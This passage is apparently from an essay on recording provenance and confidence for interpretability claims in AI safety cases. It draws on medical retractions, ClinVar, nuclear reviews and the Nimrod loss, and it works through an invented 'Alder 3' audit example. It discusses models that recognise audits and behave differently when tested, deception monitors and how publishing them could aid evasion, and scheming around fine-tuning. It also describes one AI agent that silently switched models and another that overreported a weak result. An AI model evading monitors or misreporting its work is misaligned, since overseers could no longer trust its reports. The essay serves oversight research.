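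Suppose three trials of equal size test a drug. In the first, the drug saves five lives per hundred patients, and in each of the others it causes one death per hundred. The average is one life saved. Without the first trial, the average becomes one life lost, so the drug appears harmful. If there were instead nineteen other trials of the same size, averaging one life saved, removing the first would only lower the average from 1.2 to 1.

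Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, did this recalculation for 3,902 published meta-analyses that included retracted trials. Removing those trials reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4 per cent of cases and changed whether the result was statistically significant in 16.0 per cent. As in the example, meta-analyses with fewer trials were more likely to change. The team also traced 68 reviews with badly distorted conclusions and found that 157 clinical guideline documents had used them.

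Most conclusions therefore survived, but nobody could have known which ones without redoing the calculations. Few reviewers do this, and *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Direct reminders achieve little more. A year after researchers emailed the teams behind 86 reviews and guidelines that had relied on retracted trials, only nine had published any kind of notice. Some teams replied that their review was too old to be worth correcting, although other researchers were still citing it.

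A developer has an advantage here because it usually controls both the interpretability claim and the safety case that uses it. It can record which conclusions depend on a feature label and reassess them when the label changes. It would still have to tell any outside reviewer, such as METR, about the change.

Links of this kind can also suggest what else to recheck. Mohasel Arjomandi took the retractions known in January 2024 and followed 10.5 million biomedical papers until October 2026. Among papers that cited exactly one retracted paper, 0.27 per cent were later retracted themselves, compared with 0.035 per cent of those that cited none. Papers with such citations were still about three times as likely to be retracted as others from the same journal and year. But 84 per cent of the later retractions were of papers that cited no retracted work. After finding one faulty label, a developer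 should first recheck claims that share its data or method, but stopping there would miss most other faults.

*Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* recommends that reviewers recheck the status of every included study just before they publish. Developers could do the same for the papers and feature labels cited in a system card, which would take very little work.

### How ClinVar records what a genetic variant does

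A laboratory that finds an unusual variant in a patient's DNA has to judge whether it causes disease. The standard American scheme has five categories: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. A woman with a variant classified as pathogenic in *BRCA1*, a gene linked to breast and ovarian cancer, may decide to have her ovaries removed, which would be needless if the variant were in fact benign.

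Laboratories share these judgements through ClinVar, a free public database. Landrum, Chitipiralla and colleagues (2024), in *ClinVar*, count more than 3 million variants from over 2,800 organisations. Each submission records the organisation's name, its classification of the variant and when it last evaluated the variant. Each submission also has a version number, which goes up when the organisation changes the submission. NCBI, the US government centre that runs ClinVar, explains in *Representation of classifications in ClinVar* that the database also groups the submissions about a variant into an aggregate record. If two laboratories disagree, readers can see both opinions and who holds them.

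A star rating shows how much review a classification has had. *An enhanced workflow for variant interpretation in UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot improves consistency and reuse* gives the levels as follows.

| Stars | Source of the classification |
|---|---|
| 0 | One submitter, with no stated criteria |
| 1 | One submitter, with stated criteria |
| 2 | Several submitters with stated criteria, who agree |
| 3 | An expert panel |
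| 4 | A group that issues clinical practice guidelines |

NCBI gives the classifications of recognised guideline groups precedence over all others. At the other end, ClinGen's *Review Status* lists "flagged submission" as a zero-star category, so ClinVar can mark a doubtful entry without deleting it. (ClinGen is a programme that organises the expert panels.)

The stars are separate from the classification. An expert panel can examine a variant thoroughly and conclude that its significance is uncertain, and that conclusion gets three stars, while a single laboratory's "pathogenic" may get only one. System cards could likewise report how well a label was checked separately from the label itself. At present, a reader who sees the label "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" cannot easily tell whether a language model wrote it in a few seconds or three researchers spent a week testing it.

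### How often the classifications change

Estimates of how often laboratories reclassify genetic variants vary widely. *The effects of genomic germline variant reclassification on clinical cancer care* describes 1,816 variants in cancer-related genes, none initially classed as benign. Laboratories reclassified 17.3 per cent of them, typically after about three and a half years but in one case after twenty. About 90 per cent of the distinct reclassifications were downgrades, which made the variant look less dangerous.

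Downgrades are common because many of these variants start out as "uncertain" and most rare variants turn out to be harmless. *Re-evaluation of variants of uncertain significance in patients with hereditary arrhythmogenic disorders* re-examined 53 uncertain variants linked to heart-rhythm disorders and reclassified 32 per cent. Only 6 per cent became "likely pathogenic". *How does re-classification of variants of unknown significance (VUS) impact the management* reports an exception, a group of *BRCA*-tested patients in which 13 uncertain variants were upgraded and 8 were downgraded.

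Variants first classified as pathogenic show a different pattern. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* followed 4,917 variants for inherited metabolic diseases that ClinVar listed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic between 2014 and 2020. By the end, 34 per cent had changed in classification or star rating. In more than three-quarters of these cases the evidence had become stronger, often because a second laboratory agreed. The evidence had become weaker for about 8 per cent of all 4,917 variants.

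The reclassification rate also depends on how long ago a variant was first reported and whether anybody rechecks it. In *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases*, researchers reclassified more than 40 per cent of heart-disease variants that laboratories had first reported at least five years earlier, 35 per cent of those reported in 2018, and far fewer of the newest. *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions* cites a rate of about 6 per cent for uncertain variants across ClinVar and found higher rates in a research project on particular genes. ClinVar's rate may be low partly because laboratories do not resubmit variants they have rechecked, or never recheck them.

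AI developers have published nothing comparable for feature labels. If a developer never rechecks its labels, a lack of revisions is not evidence that they are accurate. Developers could start by rechecking a random sample of the labels in each system card a year later and reporting how many changed and in which direction. The results would also give them evidence for setting the safety margin that the EU's Code requires.

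The cancer study also found that reclassification was most common among patients from minority groups. Genetic databases include fewer people of non-European ancestry, so laboratories have less evidence about variants common only in those populations. Feature labels may have a similar weakness. A label based mostly on English text could be less reliable when the model processes Swahili, and a developer that samples only English would not discover this.

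### Who has to tell the patient

A reclassification helps patients and their families only if they hear about it. In the *BRCA* study, the 13 upgrades affected 31 patients, and relatives who carried the same variants were offered closer monitoring or other care. Someone had to contact those families first, and geneticists disagree about who is responsible for doing that.

The laboratory usually learns of the change first, which is the main argument for making it responsible. But the laboratory may have no contact details for the patient, and the doctor who ordered the test may have retired. The doctor knows the patient's history but can't check every old result against a database that changes constantly. Patients have the most at stake, yet few would think to ask whether a five-year-old test result still holds. In 2019 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics described recontact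 as a responsibility shared by the laboratory, the doctor and the patient. Critics can reasonably reply that each party may expect another to act.

According to the FDA, the US regulator, ClinGen publishes a procedure for its expert panels to re-evaluate genetic variants and resolve conflicting classifications. The procedure requires a panel to keep its own classifications current, but doesn't specify who tells the patient when a classification changes.

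A similar problem can arise in interpretability when a developer discovers that a label is wrong after an outside reviewer has cited it and a hospital has begun using a product whose safety documents mention it. Only the developer is sure to know about the change. It also usually knows who its reviewers and business customers are, so the case for making it responsible for telling them is stronger than it is for a genetic laboratory.

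### Where features differ from variants

Feature labelling resembles variant classification. Both fields have millions of items and too few experts to examine more than a small fraction. The evidence for most labels is thin, but people still make serious decisions based on some of them.

A genetic variant is the same wherever it occurs. Laboratories in Toronto and Seoul can identify the same change in *BRCA1*, so their evidence adds up over the years. A feature, by contrast, belongs to one autoencoder trained on one version of one model. If the developer retrains either, the old feature may have no exact counterpart, and the evidence for its label may not carry over. A database like ClinVar for features would need to record the model and autoencoder versions for every entry, and many entries would soon be obsolete. Anthropic published system cards for three successive versions of Fable and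 Mythos between June and November 2026, so the three-and-a-half-year delay typical of a genetic laboratory would be far too long.

Geneticists can also check their classifications against carriers' health. If many carriers of a supposedly dangerous variant live to 90 without the disease, the classification is probably wrong. Interpretability researchers usually have no such independent check on a feature labelled "deception". Agreement between laboratories is weaker evidence if they all used the same language model to write their labels.

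Most outsiders cannot examine the features of a commercial model. ClinVar gives a classification two stars when independent submitters agree on it. Interpretability claims about a commercial model could not earn an equivalent rating unless its developer gave other groups access.

### Periodic review of nuclear plants

A nuclear plant may run for 40 years or more, during which its equipment ages and scientists learn more about earthquakes, floods and materials. Many countries therefore require a periodic safety review, usually every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) divides the review into 14 subjects, including the condition of equipment, the analysis of hazards, and lessons from other plants and from research. Reviewers compare the plant with current standards as well as those in force when it was built, then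 consider the findings from all 14 subjects together.

For AI, this last step would help with relabellings that each seem immaterial but add up, because reviewers would assess them together, at the latest when the next review was due.

Ten years is longer than most AI models stay in use. Even for reactors, a review every ten years is not enough on its own, so some safety cases also set limits that operators check more often. At Hunterston B in Scotland, the safety case for one reactor allowed for up to 350 cracks of a certain type in the core's graphite bricks. Inspections in 2018 found about 370. The safety case therefore no longer covered the reactor's condition, although this did not prove that the reactor was dangerous. EDF, the operator, kept the reactor shut until the regulator accepted a new case in 2020.

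A safety case for an AI model could include similar limits. For example, its conclusion might hold only while the "deception" feature misses no more than 5 per cent of known lies. The developer would then have agreed what a worse result means before it had a commercial reason to explain the result away.

A new finding can still go unused if nobody has to act on it while experts check it. In 2008 TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, more than twice the height the plant was prepared for. The company asked an engineering society to study the risk further and did not strengthen the plant's defences in the meantime. In March 2011 a tsunami of about that height flooded the plant and caused three reactors to melt down. For a developer that suspects a monitor doesn't work, the equivalent precaution would be to add a second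 monitor or restrict the model's access during the investigation.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, calls for safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a specific claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or at least in doubt, even if there has been no accident.

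An ordinary performance figure may not show that a claim in a safety case is wrong. A self-driving car could have an excellent accident record while passing closer to cyclists than its safety case claims. An indicator that tracks that distance would reveal the error before anybody was hurt.

A developer might make the interpretability claim that its "deception" feature fires on at least 95 per cent of lies, and could test the feature each week on 200 new examples of lying. If the true rate were exactly 95 per cent, the developer should expect about 10 misses a week and would see 20 or more by chance less than once in 200 weeks. A week with 20 misses would therefore be good grounds for reopening the claim. Proposals for "dynamic" safety cases, which update as evidence arrives, extend this approach to AI.

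An indicator can be no better than the examples it is based on, and natural examples of deception are as scarce for indicators as they are for probes. Companies also publish little about their indicators, so outsiders can't yet judge how many false claims the method has caught.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot pipe in a compartment near the wing. The pipe had been part of the design since the 1960s, but later modifications, including the equipment for refuelling in flight, had made the danger worse.

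The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed the Nimrod's safety case only about a year and a half before the aircraft was lost. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. The people who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they saw the safety case largely as a way to document this. When the main contractor, BAE Systems, presented its work as finished in 2004, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and it did not make this clear to its customer.

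A further warning came that November, when a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod. In the inquiry's view, this should have prompted a fresh look at the risk from such pipes across the fleet. Engineers dealt with the failed part, but nobody reconsidered the wider argument that the aircraft was safe.

Haddon-Cave found that many military safety cases were too long, too remote from the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, and likely to go unused once finished. He recommended shorter documents, written with the help of those people, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage writers from assuming that the aircraft was safe.

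An AI developer could adopt two of these lessons directly. It could put the number of unresolved doubts about its interpretability claims on the first page of the safety case, where a manager approving a release will see it. When a monitor misses something, the developer could also require the people who repair it to check every claim that assumed the monitor worked.

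## Recording where an interpretability claim came from

When a monitor fails, the people who repair it need an existing list of the claims that depended on it working, so they can recheck them. For an interpretability claim, that list belongs in a provenance record, which describes how a team produced the claim and who relies on it. A good record lets another team repeat the work, challenge it, or withdraw the claim everywhere it appears.

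Suppose a developer audits a model called Alder 3 by giving it 400 realistic tasks with opportunities to misbehave, and the model behaves well. A sceptic objects that it may have done so because it recognised the audit. The developer replies that a feature labelled "recognises that it is being tested" was active in only 8 of the 400 conversations, and cites this in the safety case as evidence that the audit reflects the model's ordinary behaviour. If the label is wrong, the figure is not evidence about whether the model recognised the audit.

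### What the record must hold

The record should start with the exact model snapshot, meaning the saved weights the team analysed. Bai and colleagues describe a project by an AI agent whose code switched to GPT-2 Medium if the intended model failed to load. Human reviewers noticed the change but thought the agent had made it without a reason. If the software had recorded which model it loaded and why, the reviewers would not have had to guess. The snapshot also matters because a feature's effects can change late in training, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview.

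The record next lists the layer and the autoencoder version, because a feature's number doesn't identify the feature without them. For a probe, it lists the trained classifier and its threshold instead.

The record must also describe the data the team used to find the feature and the data they used to check it. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as examples of tests and users' requests as examples of ordinary use. The probe flagged 98.8 per cent of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the requests. But when a language model rewrote requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, the probe flagged 94.5 per cent of those too, because it had learned to recognise the format of a benchmark. A probe trained on data in which format and purpose varied separately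 flagged only 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests.

Neither probe flagged any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks. Devbunova studied only one fairly small model, but the result is a warning for the Alder 3 safety case. A feature that responds to a benchmark's format would stay inactive in an audit made of realistic tasks, whether or not the model recognised the audit.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes more carefully chosen data. The researchers built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a test and once as a real request. The two versions matched in style, length and topic, and none of the pairs came from the four datasets later used to evaluate the probe. Because the paper records these details, a reviewer can rule out some simple alternative explanations for the probe's results without rerunning anything.

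A team can easily leave out settings it tried and discarded, because they contribute nothing to the final result. In Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, one metric eliminated 13 of 3,960 analyses and another eliminated 3,083. A reader who saw only the surviving circuits would not know how much the choice of metric had shaped them. Mahale also kept an append-only log of every departure from the original plan, recording the date and whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result.

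A claim can be wrong because of the metric used, even when the results can be reproduced. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a study about a model that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The auditors have the model, code, random seeds and data, and they reproduce the main results. However, the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent". A component could raise that probability from 20 to 30 per cent while also raising "not urgent" from 40 to 60 per cent, at the expense of irrelevant answers. The model would still favour "not urgent" by two to one, so the component would not have influenced the decision. When the auditors compare the two answers directly, they find that several supposedly important components have little or no effect, and they reject the central claim.

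The record should also include interventions and their baselines. In another project that Bai and colleagues examined, an AI agent reported a circuit as important even though switching it off had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components. An entry listing both effects would have made the contradiction hard to miss.

The record also includes known exceptions to the claim, so that readers don't take a label as complete. For example, the GPT-2 neuron for "days of the week" did not respond to "Thursday". Another entry lists the arguments that rely on the claim, so that the developer doesn't have to search every system card, risk report and monitoring manual after a label fails.

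### Standards and databases to build on

Biologists faced a similar problem with microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. In 2001 they published MIAME, a list of the minimum information that others need to interpret a microarray experiment and potentially repeat it. The FGED Society lists MIAME's six most important elements, which have rough counterparts in interpretability.

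| MIAME element | Counterpart for a feature |
|---|---|
| Raw data | The model's recorded activations |
| Processed data behind the conclusions | Scores and counts |
| Description of the samples | The prompts and where they came from |
| Experimental design, including which data belong to which sample | Which prompts the team used to find the feature and which to check it |
| Description of the array | The model snapshot, layer and autoencoder |
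| Laboratory and data-processing methods | Code, settings and thresholds |

Brazma (2009), in *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*, reported that most scientific journals had made the guidelines a condition of publication. But the standard did not guarantee usable records. In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, two teams of analysts tried to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 articles published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two in principle and six partially or with discrepancies, and could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data were unavailable. A reviewer of an interpretability record should therefore open the files as well as check that every field has an entry.

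The FGED Society has since closed, but the standard is still in use. NCBI's *GEO and MIAME* lists the six elements for researchers who submit data to its gene-expression database, and now also applies them to DNA sequencing.

MIAME specifies what to record but offers less help with tracking changes. The web standard *PROV-DM* (W3C, 2013) provides a general vocabulary for this. Its main categories are entities (things, such as an autoencoder or a label), activities (processes that use or produce things, such as a labelling run) and agents (whoever is responsible, such as the researcher and the labelling model). A revised label is a new entity linked to the old one, which preserves the history that would be lost if a developer overwrote the label. The record can also give the time at which the old label stopped being valid.

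PROV also distinguishes between using something and deriving a result from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, a safety case can mention a feature without its conclusion depending on it, so the list of arguments should mark those that would fail without the claim. PROV also treats the record itself as an entity, so readers can find out who wrote it and when.

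According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, this public database identifies each feature by its model, autoencoder and number. Users can vote on labels, add their own and test features on new text. One feature of Llama 3.1 8B is labelled "structured data fields and metadata elements". Its entry names the model that wrote the label, the labelling method, the bot that started the process and the dataset behind the page. The page used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each. The feature is active on 0.008 per cent of tokens. If that figure comes from the same passages, the feature was active on about 250 tokens out of 3.1 million, which is not much evidence for such a broad label.

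Neuronpedia documents some labelling methods better than others. Its page for the method behind the Llama label, *oai_token-act-pair*, refers to the default prompts in the main branch of the code, which programmers can change at any time. Its *np_acts-logits-general* page links to a fixed version of the code. One of that method's recent labels should be a short phrase but contains the labelling model's long, unfinished reasoning, including abandoned ideas. Because the database stores the method and the model's name with the label, someone could search for others with the same fault. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers bulk downloads for some autoencoders, which would make the search easier.

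A public database cannot easily list the arguments that rely on a label, because a developer can cite a label without telling anyone. Developers therefore have to keep their own records of which arguments rely on each label.

### A completed record for Alder 3

All the details below are invented. "Active" means that the feature's activation rises above a fixed threshold at least once in a conversation.

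| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Version 1, 20 June 2026, by the developer's interpretability team |
| Claim | Feature 20,417 is active when Alder 3 recognises that it is being tested |
| Model | Snapshot of 12 May 2026, which the developer both audited and released |
| Location | Layer 30 of 48, autoencoder version 2 (65,536 features), activation threshold 4.0 |
| Data | 300 benchmark questions and 300 user requests to find the feature, and 200 more of each to check it |
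| Result of the check | Active on 180 of the 200 benchmark questions (90%) and 2 of the 200 requests (1%) |
| Result of the audit | Active in 8 of 400 conversations (2%) |
| Label author | A language model wrote "tests and exam questions". A researcher changed this to "recognises that it is being tested" |
| Settings tried | Nine combinations of layer and autoencoder size. The team kept the one that best separated the first set of questions and requests. In two of the others, the closest feature was active in more than 10% of audit conversations |
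| Interventions | Amplifying the feature made the model mention a test in 41 of 100 replies to ordinary requests. The team did not try switching it off |
| Baselines | Amplifying a random direction had this effect in 3 of 100 replies. The best feature in a randomised copy of the model was active on 70 of the 200 benchmark questions |
| Known exceptions | Active on 17 of 20 school quizzes that users wanted help with. Not checked on realistic tests |
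| Arguments that rely on the claim | "The audit reflects ordinary behaviour", which supports "Severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely" |
| Withheld | Model and autoencoder weights, audit tasks and user requests |

This record gives a sceptic several reasons to question the label, though it does not prove the label wrong. The language model's original label described a kind of text, whereas the researcher's version describes something the model under study knows. Every test in the data was a benchmark question, and the feature was also active on most of the school quizzes. Like Devbunova's first probe, it may respond to the format of an exam. The interventions do not rule this out, since amplifying a feature for exam questions might also make the model talk about tests.

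A second team could check this by collecting audit conversations in which the model wrote that it was being tested, then counting how often the feature was active. They could also ask about the two discarded combinations. If the developer had chosen either, it would have had to explain in the safety case why the model seemed to recognise the audit in more than a tenth of the conversations.

### Reviewing claims after publication

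A record becomes outdated if nobody adds later criticism to it. Lan and colleagues propose that interpretability researchers review claims continuously, alongside ordinary peer review, on a shared platform where anybody could post a failed replication, a partial result or a question about a single plot. Researchers already post such material, but it is scattered across forums, social media and chat servers, where others may never find it. In one forum comment, a researcher rechecked the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the original effect. The commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers, and a reader of the paper would not know about the question.

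The platform would also host guidelines. Someone might propose that every circuit study include a particular test, and others would argue for or against it with evidence from earlier studies. Professional auditors could then adopt the guidelines that survived this debate. Lan and colleagues stress that a study can pass every check and still be wrong.

Their third proposal, source-based auditing, would link each claim to the assumptions, experiments and other claims that support it. These links would be more specific than citations and could point to a single plot in a paper. If somebody showed that an assumption was false, the system would mark the claims that depended on it as doubtful and alert everyone who followed those claims. For example, if researchers showed that features found with benchmark questions usually track format, the system would alert the owners of the Alder 3 safety case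 and any outside reviewers who had signed up.

People may disagree about what a claim depends on, so the platform would let them keep different versions of the links. Language models could help trace long chains of claims, with humans checking the results. Lan and colleagues also built a simple tool in which a language model checks a written explanation against ten guidelines. A toy account of the GPT-2 circuit met eight of them, but it did not show that the result held for several random seeds or that the researchers had explored ties when choosing which components to remove. The tool can find gaps quickly, but it cannot confirm that the experiments were run as described.

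The platform remains a proposal, and it would depend on researchers volunteering their time. Lan and colleagues also answer objections of principle. One is that it is too early for standards because the field has not yet agreed on good practice. They reply that they want to begin an open process, not impose a finished framework, and that the field will be harder to organise once it is larger. This reply is most convincing for provenance, since a team can record its model snapshot and random seeds without first settling which experiments are best. Another objection is that today's techniques will become obsolete. They answer that general approaches such as interventions and circuit discovery are likely to last.

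Critics also worry that standards would restrict creative research. Lan and colleagues want guidelines to be minimal and justified by evidence, and they expect the community to drop arbitrary ones. Keeping records would still take work. A developer could reduce that work by requiring a full record only for claims that a safety case relies on, and a much shorter one for the thousands of other features that researchers look at.

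Others argue that if steering a model works, there is little need to audit the explanation. Lan and colleagues answer that somebody still has to define "works", and that a benchmark may not represent the conditions in which people later use the method. This argument from practical results is even weaker for Alder 3, because the developer's evidence is that a feature stayed inactive, and a useless feature would have stayed inactive too.

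### What a developer can withhold

Developers have good reasons to keep parts of a record private. Thieves could misuse a model's weights, users expect their requests to remain confidential, and published audit tasks may end up in the next model's training data. If a feature also serves as a monitor, publishing its exact location might help someone evade it. Developers have much weaker reasons to hide the number of settings tried, the known exceptions or the arguments that rely on a claim, because these reveal little about how to build or attack the model.

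W3C gives an example of a record for auditors that refers to restricted documents only by their identifiers. Readers can see that the documents exist, and authorised auditors can ask for them. METR similarly published a table of the evidence it could not discuss.

An identifier alone does not prevent a developer from replacing a file later. The developer can make a replacement detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character of the file would give a different code. An auditor who receives the audit transcripts a year later can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the published one. A match shows that the file has not changed, but not that its contents were correct.

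To check the contents, the auditor has to run the analysis rather than just read about it. An auditor of Alder 3 could work on the developer's own computers, so the weights never leave the building, and bring test questions and requests that the developer has not seen. The auditor could also recheck a random sample of the 400 audit conversations. If the developer had misreported 40 of them, a sample of 50 would include at least one of those more than 99 per cent of the time.

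Checking a sample of the reported results would not show the auditor whether the developer left out an analysis. To find out, the auditor could compare the record with the logs of the developer's computing cluster. The record for Alder 3 lists nine combinations of layer and autoencoder size, so if the logs contain twelve training runs, the developer would have to explain the other three.

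## Stating confidence in an interpretability claim

An auditor may confirm that every entry in the Alder 3 record is accurate and still not know how confident to be in the claim. If the developer adds the words "high confidence", readers could take them to mean that another team would also find the feature active in about 2 per cent of conversations, that "recognises that it is being tested" is the right label for the feature, or that the audit reflects the model's ordinary behaviour. The developer could be right about the first and wrong about the other two.

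### Three questions behind one word

Sample size partly determines whether the measurement would repeat. The feature was active in 8 of 400 conversations, so the rate for similar conversations is probably between 1 and 4 per cent. The team's choice of settings may matter more. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity to settings as the gap between the highest and lowest results, divided by the average. If three settings gave 2, 4 and 12 per cent, the gap would be 10 points and the average 6, so the sensitivity would be about 1.7. A sensitivity of 0 would mean that the settings made no difference. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start is a stricter test. Often fewer than half of the features recur, and the rare ones vary most.

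A measurement can also give the same result every time when its label is wrong. If the Alder 3 feature responds to the format of an exam, every rerun will find it inactive in the audit. Evidence for the label has to come from tests where rival labels predict different results. Specificity, one of the scores Barez and colleagues propose, divides an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. Amplifying the feature made Alder 3 mention being tested in 41 of 100 replies, compared with 3 for a random direction, a difference of 38 points. If it also increased mentions of school exams by 38 points, the specificity would be 0.5, and the experiment would favour neither label.

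A label is always a simplification, so some error is tolerable. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's idea that a simplification is acceptable if it is "true enough" for the decision at hand. The Alder 3 label might be true enough if the feature missed one recognised test in 20, but not if it responded only to exam questions.

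Even a correct label may have little bearing on safety. Alder 3 might behave the same way whether or not it recognises a test. The audit might also be misleading for another reason, such as tasks that were too short for misbehaviour to achieve anything.

In safety engineering, Bloomfield and Rushby's (2024) *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* similarly distinguishes a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For example, engineers may measure how much of a program their tests exercised to find out whether it contains unreachable code, which a fault could activate in operation. They then have to justify the step from the measurement to the conclusion. Interpretability adds a step, because the label comes between the measurement and the conclusion about safety.

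### The test-recognition example in numbers

The following probabilities are invented. Before looking at the feature, the developer estimates a 10 per cent chance that the audit misrepresents Alder 3's ordinary behaviour. If the label is right, the probability of low activity is 0.9 when the audit is representative but only 0.18 when it is misleading, because the most likely cause of a misleading audit is that the model recognised the test. If the label is wrong, the feature's activity is unrelated to the audit, and the probability of low activity is 0.9 in both cases.

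Let *q* be the chance that the label is right. The probability of low activity in a misleading audit is then:

*L* = 0.18*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*)

After the team observes low activity, the chance that the audit is misleading becomes:

0.1 × *L* / (0.1 × *L* + 0.9 × 0.9)

If the label is certain, *L* is 0.18 and the result is 0.018/0.828, or 2.2 per cent. If the label has a 60 per cent chance of being right, *L* is 0.468 and the result is 0.0468/0.8568, or 5.5 per cent.

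| Chance that the label is right | Chance that the audit is misleading |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2% |
| 90% | 3.0% |
| 60% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 7.8% |
| Evidence withdrawn | 10% |

A developer that is 60 per cent sure of a feature's label but writes as if it were certain understates the risk by more than half. The low activity found in the audit cannot make up for doubts about the label, because a useless feature would have been inactive too. It slightly reduces the chance that the label is right, from 60 to 58 per cent.

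A high final figure can hide weak evidence. If the developer were 60 per cent confident in the label, it could truthfully report being 94.5 per cent sure that the audit is representative, but it was already 90 per cent sure before anyone looked at the feature. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain how Assurance 2.0 deals with this by weighing evidence by how much it changes the assessors' belief. The simplest measure is the difference between the two figures, here 4.5 points. Another is the ratio of the probability of the evidence if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. For Alder 3 this ratio is 5 if the label is certain, 1.9 at 60 per cent confidence, and 1 if the label is wrong, which means the evidence has no weight. Assurance 2.0 sets no minimum weight, so the developer would have to choose one and defend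 it.

### Findings that share a source

The developer might strengthen its argument with a second feature from the same autoencoder, labelled "suspects a hidden evaluator", which was also mostly inactive. If each label independently had a 60 per cent chance of being right, the second finding would reduce the risk from 5.5 to 2.9 per cent. But if the team found both features using the same benchmark questions, a flaw in those questions would probably make both labels wrong. If the labels are either both right or both wrong, the risk would fall only to 4.5 per cent.

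Adding more features of this kind would hardly help. With ten of them, the risk would be 4.3 per cent, because there would still be a 40 per cent chance that none of the labels was right. A developer that treated the ten features as independent would calculate a risk below 0.02 per cent.

Features from one autoencoder share its training data, its random initialization and the sparsity penalty that causes absorption, and often the same language model has labelled them all. Separate autoencoders trained by one team may still share prompts, thresholds and habits of interpretation. Barrett and colleagues describe the same problem in a company's plan for responding to cyberattacks, where the people who detect an attack, update the safety case and shut down the model may share a budget and a team.

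A second piece of evidence adds most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false, even given the first. Once one feature has stayed inactive, its neighbour is likely to stay inactive too, even if the claim is false, so the neighbour's inactivity adds little. Comparing Alder 3's behaviour in the audit with its behaviour in a sample of real conversations would add much more, because the comparison would not use the autoencoder or its labels.

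### Probabilities for a whole safety case

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, treat probability as only one of four views of confidence. Assessors also check that the argument is logically sound, search for defeaters, and decide whether the remaining doubts are acceptable. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* states that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement". The aim is an "indefeasible" case, meaning assessors are confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. A safety case can cite a doubtful label and still meet this standard, as long as the decision to release the model would be the same without the label.

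Barrett and colleagues tried out the probabilistic part on a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment argues that a developer could take its model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. It rests on three claims, about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting down the model, and on four supporting assumptions. With illustrative confidences of 60 to 90 per cent in each of the seven parts, the confidence in the whole is their product:

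0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.17

A more cautious method adds up the doubts about each part, without assuming that the parts are independent. The doubts total 150 per cent, so the confidence is zero. For 95 per cent confidence in the fragment, the developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in every part. Confidence in feature labels is far lower than that. Both methods also penalise thoroughness, because stating one more uncertain assumption always lowers the result.

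Bloomfield and Rushby have since stopped recommending either method for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) explains that the calculated confidence in the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument works. In their replacement, they consider why a claim has several parts. If two different kinds of evidence address the same concern, the second can raise confidence. For Alder 3, this would favour the comparison with real conversations over another feature.

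Someone still has to estimate the probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tested a version of the Delphi method in which 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played experts in 40 roles, such as economist and policy analyst. As in any Delphi panel, they gave estimates, saw a summary of one another's answers and revised their own. On 100 forecasting questions with known answers, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasts on the website Metaculus, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from a published safety case template. It gave seven of them a 62 to 73 per cent chance of being valid, and gave 19 per cent to the eighth, that a model might scheme to get round fine-tuning.

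Repeated runs gave similar estimates, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, but this shows only that the measurement is repeatable. The estimates could all be wrong in the same way, because fifty copies of one model share its blind spots, much as features share the blind spots of their autoencoder. The forecasting questions also had known answers, whereas nobody knows how many of the eight defeaters are valid.

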